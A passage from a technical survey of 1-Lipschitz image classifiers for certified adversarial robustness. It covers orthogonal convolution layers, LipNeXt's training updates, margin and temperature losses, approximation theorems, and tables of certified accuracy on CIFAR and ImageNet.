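The simplest workaround is reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO). It orthogonalizes the reshaped kernel that Miyato and colleagues normalized, then divides it by the largest factor by which overlapping patches can amplify a signal, which is 3 for a 3-by-3 kernel. This guarantees that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, but it also shrinks many signals. The method is still used, for example in *LipSSD* (2026), which builds an object detector mostly from RKO layers.

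**Composing small kernels.** *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* introduced a construction called BCOP, which builds an orthogonal kernel from pieces only two pixels wide. Let x(i) be the list of channel values at pixel i in a row that wraps around at its ends, and let N be a projection matrix, so that N = N² = Nᵀ. One piece computes

y(i) = N·x(i) + (I − N)·x(i+1).

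The piece splits each pixel's channel values into two parts and moves one part over by a pixel. The two terms in y(i) are perpendicular, so ‖y(i)‖² = ‖N·x(i)‖² + ‖(I − N)·x(i+1)‖². When we sum this around the row, each pixel contributes both of its parts exactly once, so the total length stays the same.

Two orthogonal convolutions applied in sequence are equivalent to a single orthogonal convolution with a larger kernel. BCOP uses this property to build a 2-by-2 kernel from a vertical and a horizontal piece, then adds a second pair to make it 3-by-3. The layer also includes an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels. The method cannot produce every orthogonal convolution, and a 3-by-3 kernel requires five orthogonalizations and a series of kernel compositions at every training step.

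In the Fourier domain, a convolution that wraps around at the edges becomes one matrix per spatial frequency, with as many rows and columns as there are channels. The convolution is orthogonal exactly when all these matrices are unitary, the complex version of orthogonal. To make each matrix unitary, Trockman and Kolter use the Cayley transform, LOT uses the polar factor, and BRO uses the block reflector.

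There is one matrix per pixel, so a 32-by-32 input has 1,024 matrices and a 224-by-224 input has 50,176, although symmetry lets the program skip about half. Orthogonalizing each matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of channels. The resulting kernel is generally as large as the image, so the network still needs Fourier transforms at prediction time. The convolution also wraps around, which makes the left and right edges of the image neighbours. LOT avoids this by adding a border of zeros before the convolution and removing it afterwards.

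SOC uses small kernels and replaces matrix powers in the exponential series with repeated convolutions. Each additional term requires one more convolution on the input. AOL is much simpler to adapt. It convolves the kernel with itself and derives one scaling factor per input channel, and the computation needed doesn't depend on the image size.

Image networks usually shrink the picture by using a stride of two, which means moving the kernel two pixels at a time. Such a convolution has no inverse, so the Cayley method cannot handle it directly. Most orthogonal layers emulate the stride by stacking each 2-by-2 block of pixels into four times as many channels. Boissin and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* that this makes the orthogonalization 64 times slower, because its running time grows with the cube of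 the number of channels.

The AOC layer supports strides directly. The AOC paper proved that RKO is exactly orthogonal when the stride equals the kernel width. The patches then tile the image without overlapping, so no correction factor is needed. AOC composes such a kernel with a BCOP kernel to obtain any kernel size and any stride up to that size. Both kernels must preserve lengths, or both must be projections that only lose information, because a mixture is generally not orthogonal. AOC also supports dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the pixels they read, and *LipSSD* uses it for the one dilated layer in its detector.

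### LipNeXt: moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

Hu and colleagues dropped both the formula and the convolution. In LipNeXt the weight matrix W is orthogonal from the start, and each training step multiplies it by another orthogonal matrix:

W_new = W · exp(−ηS), with S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW).

G is the gradient and η the learning rate. S is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and multiplying W by it keeps W orthogonal. In two dimensions, a step only changes the angle of a rotation. The paper's pseudocode omits the factor Wᵀ, which the step needs to preserve orthogonality. The forward pass uses W directly, without computing it from free parameters.

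The full exponential would be too slow to compute at every step, but the exponent is small because it contains the learning rate, which is around 0.001 for large models. Hu and colleagues therefore cut the series short according to the size of the exponent A, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

- below 0.05, they stop after A²/2;
- from 0.05 to 0.25, they add A³/6;
- from 0.25 to 1, they also add A⁴/24;
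- from 1 upwards, they compute the full exponential.

SOC cannot use such short series, because its exponent describes the whole weight matrix. In LipNeXt it describes only one step.

Cutting the series short leaves a small error. For a 2-by-2 matrix at the 0.05 threshold, one step stretches vectors by about two parts in ten million. A thousand such steps would stretch them by 0.02%, and errors also multiply across layers. LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition of each matrix at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) and resets all the singular values to 1. The result is again the polar factor, but it is computed once per epoch instead of at every step.

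The third component is a version of Lookahead, a technique that steadies training by periodically averaging the current weights with those from K steps earlier. Plain averaging would break orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector by 29%. Hu and colleagues instead add up the exponents from the last K steps, return to the old matrix and apply half of the sum. In the example above, this gives a 45-degree rotation. In higher dimensions, rotations in different planes do not commute, so the method is an approximation that works when the steps are small. Removing either Lookahead or the reset at the end of each epoch lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 by a little under one point.

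This update works only for matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz.

Hu and colleagues avoid kernels because of a theorem about single-channel convolutions. If such a convolution wraps around at the edges and preserves every distance, its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, which is 1 or −1. The convolution can therefore only shift the picture and perhaps flip its sign.

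A convolution over one row of pixels shows why. The columns of its matrix are shifted copies of the kernel, and preserving distances requires these copies to be perpendicular. Suppose the kernel has at least two non-zero weights, of which the first is a and the last is z. When one copy is shifted so that its a lines up with another copy's z, the two overlap only at that position. Their inner product is then a·z, which is not zero, so they are not perpendicular.

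The argument holds only if the kernel is small relative to the image, a condition the paper leaves out. In a row of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves every distance because its shifted copies wrap around and overlap again at the other end. The omission hardly matters for a 3-by-3 kernel on a real image.

So a layer that filters each channel separately, as many efficient image networks do, cannot blend neighbouring pixels and still preserve distances. LipNeXt leaves all the blending to matrices that act across channels and moves information between pixels by shifts alone. One block computes

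Z = σ(M·Rᵀ·shift(R(X + p)) + b).

R and M are orthogonal matrices that act on the channels at each pixel. The shift moves a different sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. R determines which combinations of channels move. The elementary piece in BCOP is similar and also moves part of the channel values by one pixel. BCOP fuses several such moves into one kernel, while LipNeXt spreads them over many layers, so each output gradually depends on a larger area of the image.

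The learnable term p marks each pixel's position, which the network needs because wrapped shifts act the same way at every position. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With one half instead of three quarters, it would be equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation before and after. At the end of the network, a pooling step replaces each channel's values with their Euclidean length, which also cannot amplify a difference.

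Accuracy depends heavily on the share of channels shifted. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 62.2% with no channels shifted, 85.0% with a quarter shifted and 79.0% with all shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel erases information about position.

### Memory, training time and prediction cost

Prach and colleagues compared seven constructions in the same convolutional architecture. The table shows how many epochs of CIFAR training each completes in two hours on one A100 graphics processor. (BCOP has fewer parameters than the headings state, because it uses fewer per kernel.)

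| Layer | 1.6 million parameters | 25 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 836 | 522 | 194 |
| AOL | 837 | 367 | 83 |
| SLL | 735 | 353 | 79 |
| SOC | 371 | 201 | 77 |
| BCOP | 127 | 94 | 24 |
| Cayley | 356 | 70 | 17 |
| LOT | 222 | 11 | no figure |

The speed ranking changes with network size. Cayley layers are almost three times as fast as BCOP in the smallest network, but slower in the two larger ones. Preparing the weights of a CPL or SOC layer takes time proportional to the square of the number of channels, as an ordinary convolution does. For the other five layer types, it grows with the cube, and for Cayley and LOT it also grows with the number of pixels. In the same training time, the 25-million-parameter network gets 11 epochs with LOT and 522 with CPL, so a slower layer may give a worse network even if it is better in theory.

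The methods differ even more in how much memory they use during training. For the same convolution, with 64 channels, a 32-by-32 input and 36,864 kernel weights, preparing the weights means storing about 184,000 intermediate numbers with AOL, 6.3 million with Cayley and 168 million with LOT at ten rounds, by the formulas in Prach and colleagues' analysis. In 32-bit precision, LOT's intermediate numbers take up about 670 megabytes for this one layer. SOC needs little memory for its weights, but it stores the result of every repeated convolution on every image in the batch.

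Most of this overhead disappears after training, because the weights no longer change and the developer can store them in finished form. AOL and BCOP layers then become ordinary convolutions. CPL and SLL need two convolutions per layer. Cayley and LOT still need Fourier transforms and store millions of numbers for the example layer. Brau and colleagues single out SOC as the exception because it computes its series on each new input and has no finished kernel to store.

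Boissin and colleagues measured a larger case, a ResNet-34 on 224-by-224 images in batches of 128:

| Layer | Training time per batch | Training memory | Prediction time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 137 ms | 4.7 GB | 50 ms |
| AOC | 239 ms | 5.3 GB | 53 ms |
| BCOP | 389 ms | 8.6 GB | 62 ms |
| Cayley | 584 ms | 19.0 GB | 247 ms |
| SOC | 664 ms | 12.8 GB | 429 ms |

Orthogonality need not slow training much, even for convolutions. AOC prepares its weights once per batch, so the added time per image falls as batches grow. At 512 images per batch, training was only 13% slower than with ordinary convolutions. AOC is faster than BCOP partly because its implementation composes the small kernels in parallel instead of one after another.

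LipNeXt scales to larger networks. On eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes to train for one ImageNet epoch, while BRONet, the network built from BRO layers, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to BRONet's Fourier transforms, which need complex numbers at relatively high precision. LipNeXt uses ordinary matrix multiplication in 16-bit arithmetic, although the proof assumes exact numbers. Each weight update requires at most five extra matrix multiplications.

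### The rest of the network, and checking the code

A network of orthogonal layers loses its guarantee if any other component can amplify a perturbation. Batch normalization, a standard step that rescales each channel to a fixed spread, amplifies differences when the original spread is small. *Orthogonium* (2026), which describes a library of 1-Lipschitz layers, replaces it with a version that only subtracts the average. The skip connections of ordinary residual networks, which compute x + f(x), can double a difference. Trockman and Kolter instead use the weighted average αf(x) + (1 − α)x, with α between 0 and 1, which cannot amplify a difference if f is 1-Lipschitz.

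Errors in the code are harder to notice, because a network that breaks the constraint still trains and may score well. Prach and colleagues test for them by tracking how widely the outputs for a batch of images spread around their average. In a 1-Lipschitz network, this spread cannot grow from one layer to the next. The published code for ECO, another orthogonal convolution, failed the test in their architecture, and power iteration confirmed that its layers had norms different from 1, so they excluded ECO from the comparison. *Orthogonium* reports fixing a similar error in Householder activations, a relative of MaxMin, whose code lacked a factor of 1/√2. Ten layers with that error could amplify a difference by a factor of 32.

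## How are these networks trained to leave wide margins, and what can they represent?

A network with a proven Lipschitz bound can still have a CRA near zero. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier under a Lipschitz bound of 128. It classified 88.55% of the test images correctly, but its CRA at 36/255 was 0.77%. The same architecture trained under a bound of 4 had a clean accuracy of 78.17% and a CRA of 62.12%. Either network can be rescaled to a bound of 1 without changing its predictions or its radii, so the difference comes from training.

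### Cross-entropy and the scale of the scores

Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, it equals log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the correct class's score minus the other's, which is negative if the prediction is wrong.

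An unconstrained network can reduce the cross-entropy loss just by scaling up its scores. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proves that if training drives this loss towards zero, the network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

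A 1-Lipschitz network cannot inflate its scores in this way. It needs a margin of only √2 · 36/255, or about 0.2, to certify an image at radius 36/255. With two classes, that margin corresponds to a probability of 55%, so the cross-entropy loss is still close to its value for an undecided image. Training therefore keeps widening the image's margin almost as strongly as it corrects a mistake on another image.

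Developers adjust this with a temperature t, by which they divide the scores before the softmax. Dividing by t also divides the Lipschitz constant by t. Training a 1-Lipschitz network at t = 1/128 is therefore the same problem as training a network with L = 128 at t = 1. (Béthune and colleagues multiply by τ instead, so a high τ in their paper is a low temperature here.)

### Adding a required margin

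The most direct loss for certification at a distance ε is the hinge loss:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

It is zero once the image has a certified radius of ε, and otherwise equals the missing margin.

In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the usual loss, where c is the radius the developer wants to certify and L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The correct class must originally lead by that amount just to tie after the addition. They recompute L at each step, which takes about as much computation as processing one extra image per batch. Because L is part of the loss, training can reduce the loss either by widening margins or by lowering L.

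Lipschitz-margin training also tightened the bound. In an ordinary network, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find, but after this training it was 1.4 times. They also trained a 16-layer network this way on photographs of house numbers. Its clean accuracy was 96.38%, compared with 98.30% for a Parseval network, but its accuracy under an attack of size 0.5 was 55.11%, compared with 17.92%. The Parseval penalty acts on the weights but does nothing to widen margins, and batch normalization can undo its effect.

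Prach and Lampert added a temperature. Brau and colleagues write the resulting loss as

t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y).

Here y is the correct class, e_y is a list with a 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and m is the offset, typically √2·L·ε. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so subtracting m from the correct class's score has the same effect as adding it to all the others. At t = 1, this is Lipschitz-margin training.

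With two classes, the strength with which this loss pushes a margin upwards is

1 / (1 + exp((M − m)/t)).

If an image's margin is 0.5 above the target m, the push is 0.38 at t = 1 but only 0.00005 at t = 0.05. If the margin is 0.5 below the target, the push is 0.62 at t = 1 and almost exactly 1 at t = 0.05. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on images that miss the target, and as t approaches zero the loss becomes the hinge loss. Without an offset, the target is a margin of zero, so training largely ignores an image once it is barely on the correct side of the boundary, which gives high accuracy but thin margins.

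### What temperature trades away

Béthune and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network, using no offset and no data augmentation:

| Temperature t | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.5 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
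| 2 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 4 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

Clean accuracy fell steadily as the temperature t rose, while CRA peaked at t = 0.5 for the smallest distance, 1 for the next and 2 for the largest. A developer therefore has to decide which distance matters before choosing t. Higher temperatures also made the certificates tighter. At t = 0.125, accuracy under a gradient attack of size 36/255 was 22 points above CRA, but at t = 4 the gap was only 2.5 points.

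At very high temperatures the push is nearly the same for every image, so training maximizes the average margin, with mistakes counted as negative. This can cause misclassifications even when the classes are separable. Suppose a line has two positive examples at 0, one negative at 1, one positive at 2 and two negatives at 3. A 1-Lipschitz score that falls steadily from left to right, such as 1.5 − x, has a total margin of 5, the largest possible. But any such score is higher at 1 than at 2, so it misclassifies at least one of those two examples. A 1-Lipschitz score that classifies all six correctly has a total margin below 4.

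Béthune and colleagues show that the maximum average margin measures the Wasserstein distance between the classes, which is the least average distance needed to move the examples of one class onto those of the other. They also prove that the error of a classifier trained for it can come arbitrarily close to 50%, even if the classes do not overlap. The HKR loss, which Serrurier and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines this objective with a hinge:

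−y·f(x) + α · max(0, m − y·f(x)).

Here y is 1 or −1 and f(x) is a single score. A small α favours raising the average margin, and a large α favours getting every example past the margin m.

### Abstaining, and choosing where to push

GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) introduced in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, builds the certificate into the classification itself. The network gets one extra class, ⊥, which means "cannot certify". In Brau and colleagues' notation, its score is

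F_⊥(x) = max F_j(x) + √2·L·ε,

where the maximum is over all classes except the predicted one. This is the runner-up's score plus the most that the gap could shrink within a distance ε. If the predicted class still scores higher than ⊥, the prediction has a certified radius of at least ε. (The original paper uses a separate Lipschitz bound for each class and replaces √2·L with the sum of two of them.)

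Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to the enlarged list of classes, and ⊥ is never the correct answer. To reduce the loss, the network must be both correct and certifiable. Leino and colleagues got better results by separating these two goals:

CrossEntropy(F(x), y) + λ · KL(F̄(x) ‖ F(x)).

F̄ is the network with the extra class. KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ sets its weight. The second term is small when ⊥ receives little probability.

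GloRo does not require 1-Lipschitz layers. Its Lipschitz bound, L, is the product of the layers' spectral norms, and training reduces L because it appears in the loss. On CIFAR-10, L ended at 15.8, compared with more than ten million for an ordinary network. The steepest slope Leino and colleagues found in the GloRo network was 11.0. As with Parseval networks, the proof depends on computing the norms correctly after training. Brau and colleagues cite later work that found exploitable errors in the published code.

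EMMA, a later loss from 2023, replaces the single offset m with one offset per class, which depends on the runner-up for the current image. Brau and colleagues explain that this loss requires a large radius against the closest competing class, instead of against all classes equally. If a picture of a cat has "dog" as its runner-up, training focuses more on widening the gap between "cat" and "dog" than the gap between "cat" and "truck".

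The logit annealing loss that Lai and colleagues use for BRONet reduces the push on images whose margins are already well above the target. At t = 1, as calculated above, an image 0.5 past its target still receives a push of 0.38. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot make its scores steeper to give every image a wide enough margin, so widening a margin that is already sufficient can leave another image without a certificate.

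### LiST: letting the Lipschitz constant vary

Chiron and colleagues choose the scale automatically, based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Temperature scaling, the standard correction for a trained network, divides the network's scores by the number T that best fits its probabilities to held-out images, and T is above 1 when the network is overconfident.

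LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) repeats this measurement during training. After each epoch it computes T on a held-out tenth of the training set and then updates the network's Lipschitz bound:

L_new = L / T.

LiST tightens the network's Lipschitz bound, L, when the network is overconfident and loosens it when the network is underconfident. It spreads L evenly over the 18 layers, so the final CIFAR-10 bound of 34.66 lets each layer amplify a difference between its inputs by a factor of up to about 1.22. Starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final bounds within 3% of one another. Once L settles, LiST freezes it and trains for another 100 epochs with the held-out images included. The whole process took about 2,200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

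The table gives averages over three runs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed L = 1 | 63.14% | 23.02% | 55.89% |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.17% | 13.46% | 62.12% |
| Fixed L = 16 | 85.49% | 3.21% | 47.20% |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.73% | 1.60% | 30.83% |
| Fixed L = 128 | 88.55% | 5.51% | 0.77% |
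| LiST, no offset | 86.59% | 0.79% | 34.52% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 1.17% | 63.06% |

Without an offset, LiST reaches high accuracy but a modest CRA. The 34.52% is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 25.78% for a CIFAR-10 run with a final bound of 34.66. On harder datasets, CRA without an offset was 10.39% for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 12.92% for Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

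With an offset of 3, LiST certifies about one point more than the fixed bound of 4 and loses a little over one point of clean accuracy. Its clear advantage is calibration, but Chiron and colleagues tested the fixed networks without temperature scaling. Temperature scaling would not change those networks' predictions or radii, so the network with L = 4 could probably be calibrated afterwards and keep its 62.12%. With LiST, the developer doesn't have to search over L but must still choose the offset by hand, and the offset determines how much the network certifies.

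### Which classifiers does the constraint exclude?

A limit on slope need not prevent a classifier from making complicated decisions, because a classifier only has to get the order of its scores right. Béthune and colleagues quote an earlier paper that blamed "representational limitations" for the weak results of Lipschitz methods. That objection is sound for regression, where the output values themselves matter, because no 1-Lipschitz function can match one whose output changes twice as fast as its input.

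Rescaling turns any ordinary network into a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions, but it keeps the same poor radii. For two-class problems, Béthune and colleagues give a better construction, in which f(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. If two points on the same side are r apart, their distances to the boundary differ by at most r. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most r. In both cases f changes by at most r, so f is 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary is. Its certified radius |f(x)| is exactly the distance to the boundary, which is the largest radius any certificate could give.

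Béthune and colleagues tested this in two ways. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a curve with almost fractal detail, on a grid of 400 by 400 pixels, and stopped when the average error fell below 1. They also replaced all the labels in CIFAR-100 with random ones, so that the only way to fit them was to memorize every image. A 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers did so:

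| Loss | Accuracy on training images | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, t = 1/256 | 99.9% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| HKR, α = 256, m = 36/255 | 99.8% | 91% | 19% |

The two networks had the same architecture, the same Lipschitz bound and almost the same accuracy, but the HKR network certified more than twice as many images at the smaller distance. Both classified 1% of new images correctly, which is chance level. A Lipschitz constraint does not by itself prevent memorization, and a network can have certified radii around training images without learning anything useful.

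Béthune and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of examples that a 1-Lipschitz classifier can fit under every possible labelling, if it abstains when its score is below a margin m. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, and they conclude that networks can be arbitrarily large without risking overfitting if m is well chosen. But the bound grows roughly as (1/m)ⁿ, where n is the number of input values. For 32-by-32 colour images and a margin of 36/255, it exceeds 10^5,000, so the theorem offers no practical protection against overfitting.

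The data impose a stricter limit. If two images with different labels are a distance d apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than d under any classifier, with or without a Lipschitz constraint.

A single Lipschitz bound for the whole input space must cover even steep regions that contain no images, so it can be looser than local bounds. Leino and colleagues proved that using a global bound need not lose any certificates. Suppose a network is provably robust at a distance ε on a finite set of images, with a separate local bound for each. Images with different labels must then be more than 2ε apart. Now classify every point by its nearest image in the set. A point z on the new boundary is equally close to two images with different labels, and no other image is closer. For any image x in the set, at least one of these two has a different label from x, so it is more than 2ε from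 x. It is also at least as close to z as x is, so by the triangle inequality x is more than ε from z. The signed distance to this boundary therefore certifies all the same images with a global bound of 1.

These constructions prove that suitable functions exist, but training may not find them. The Lipschitz constraint should matter less as L grows, yet in Chiron and colleagues' experiments, accuracy at L = 128 was 88.55%, compared with 92.95% for an unconstrained ResNet-18. The constrained version also had different layers, activations and normalization, so the gap cannot be attributed to a single cause. Still, the expressiveness argument does not remove this loss of accuracy in practice.

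### Approximation theorems

Anil and colleagues showed that one kind of GroupSort network, built from 1-Lipschitz layers, can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function to any accuracy on any closed and bounded region. Other networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers might be unable to come close to some of these functions.

The proof adapts the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximation, and requires a family of 1-Lipschitz functions with two properties. First, for any two points x and x′ and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between those points, some function in the family must take those values there. Second, for any f and g in the family, their pointwise maximum and minimum must also be in the family. GroupSort provides the second property directly, since sorting the pair (f, g) produces the maximum and minimum.

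The theorem assumes different weight constraints from those used in most certified networks. In Béthune and colleagues' version, each row of the first matrix has Euclidean length at most 1, and in every later matrix the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. The size of a change in a hidden layer is therefore the largest change in any single value. If f and g each change by at most r, the pair also changes by at most r under this measure, but it can change by √2·r in Euclidean distance, so placing two 1-Lipschitz networks side by side can break the Euclidean constraint. Brau and colleagues caution that the result does not immediately carry over to the Euclidean setting used for certification.

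For ReLU, Brau and colleagues point to a 2025 theorem by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb. It proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on such a region. The CPL layer shows how a residual connection helps. With W = (1, −1) and no bias, it maps the pair (a, b) to

(a − ReLU(a − b), b + ReLU(a − b)).

One residual ReLU layer can sort a pair (a, b). It swaps the two numbers if a is larger than b and otherwise leaves them unchanged, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 3).

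Neither theorem states how large the network must be. Both also cover only functions with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for several outputs, although most classifiers have one score per class. In principle, using a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class avoids this problem. Each network approximates the signed distance to the edge of its class's region, positive inside and negative outside. For an input at distance d from the decision boundary, the correct class's score is d and every other score is at most −d, so the margin is at least 2d. Moving the input by r shrinks the margin between two 1-Lipschitz scores by at most 2r, which gives a certified radius of d, up to the approximation error. In practice, the classes share all layers except the last, and whether an equivalent result holds for such networks remains open.

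## How much accuracy is certified, and what do size and data add?

Researchers most often compare 1-Lipschitz networks by their CRA on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. In the results that Hu and colleagues compiled for LipNeXt, CRA rises from 61.4% for a 2021 network to 73.2% for LipNeXt in 2026, and to 81.7% with synthetic training images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, the best CRA at the same radius is 41.2%.

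### Small images

All the networks in the CIFAR-10 table were trained only on the standard training set. LiResNet, an earlier residual network by Hu and others, uses power iteration to bound each block's Lipschitz constant and penalizes the product of these bounds during training.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
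| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC (2021) | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| CPL (2022) | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| LOT (2022) | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
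| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

LiResNet made the largest single improvement, beating SLL by five points of CRA at 36/255 and nearly eight points of clean accuracy. Since then, CRA at the smallest radius has improved slowly among models of equal size. The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt leads BRONet by only 0.6 points at 36/255, although it leads by 3.4 points at 108/255.

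AOL and SLL still have the highest CRA at 108/255, but their clean accuracy is eight to ten points below the small LipNeXt's. A developer can trade clean accuracy for CRA at large radii with any of these designs by changing the temperature and offset of the loss, so a single column of the table is a poor way to rank them.

The next table gives results for CIFAR-100 and for Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels. CRA is at 36/255.

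| Network | CIFAR-100 parameters | Clean | CRA | Tiny-ImageNet parameters | Clean | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 43.3% | 29.2% | – | – | – |
| SOC | 27 million | 47.8% | 34.8% | – | – | – |
| CPL | 236 million | 47.8% | 33.4% | – | – | – |
| LOT | 18 million | 48.8% | 35.2% | – | – | – |
| AOL | 136 million | 43.7% | 33.7% | – | – | – |
| SLL | 236 million | 47.8% | 36.7% | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.2% |
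| Sandwich | 26 million | 46.3% | 35.3% | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 53.0% | 40.2% | 83 million | 40.9% | 26.2% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |

Size alone explains little here. On Tiny-ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters did worse than a Sandwich network with 39 million.

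### What the radii cover

ImageNet results are reported at two radii, 36/255 (usual for Lipschitz networks) and 1 (usual for randomized smoothing). Shifting n values by s levels each (out of 255) produces a perturbation of Euclidean length s·√n/255. A 224-by-224 colour image, a common ImageNet format, has 150,528 values. The table gives the largest equal shift within each radius.

| Values that change | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
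|---|---|---|
| Every value in the image | 0.09 levels | 0.66 levels |
| A patch of 50 by 50 pixels | 0.4 levels | 2.9 levels |
| A patch of 10 by 10 pixels | 2.1 levels | 14.7 levels |
| One pixel, all three colours | 21 levels | 147 levels |
| One colour of one pixel | 36 levels | 255 levels |

A certificate of radius 1 covers a one-level change, the smallest possible in an 8-bit image, to any 65,025 of the values, or about 43% of them. It doesn't cover brightening the whole picture by one level, which is a distance of 1.5, or adding random noise with a standard deviation of one level, which is about equally far. It does cover strong changes to very small areas, such as turning one colour of one pixel from its lowest value to its highest. A sticker 16 pixels wide that changes every value beneath it by 100 levels is far outside the radius, at a distance of about 11.

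The same radius also allows a smaller shift per value on larger images. A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32-by-32 image, so shifting every value by the same amount produces seven times the distance. Radius 1 on ImageNet therefore allows nearly the same shift per value as 36/255 on CIFAR-10, about two thirds of a level on the 0–255 scale. By this measure, LipNeXt's 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 corresponds to its 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1.

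### ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two radii, setting the largest radius used in training to 1.5 times the test radius. No single model achieves all four figures in a row of this table.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean, model for 36/255 | CRA at 36/255 | Clean, model for 1 | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
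| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Without synthetic images, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a CRA 3.6 points higher than BRONet's at 36/255, with about 23 times as many parameters. Adding synthetic images raised BRONet's CRA by 3.1 points without making the model larger. This put BRONet slightly ahead of the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and half a point behind the two-billion-parameter one. LipNeXt might also gain from synthetic images, but the ImageNet comparison does not include LipNeXt trained with them.

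At radius 1, LipNeXt leads a LiResNet with 51 million parameters by eight points. There is no BRONet result at that radius, so the lead could come from size, design or both.

All these networks are far less accurate than ordinary image classifiers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that BEiT-large, a transformer with 305 million parameters, reaches 88.6% on ImageNet. The larger LipNeXt has more than six times as many parameters, but its clean accuracy is 32 points lower, or 48 points lower for the version trained for radius 1. Some of this gap may come from data, because BEiT, unlike LipNeXt, first trained on a much larger image collection. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of images and captions to future work.

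### Width, depth and training time

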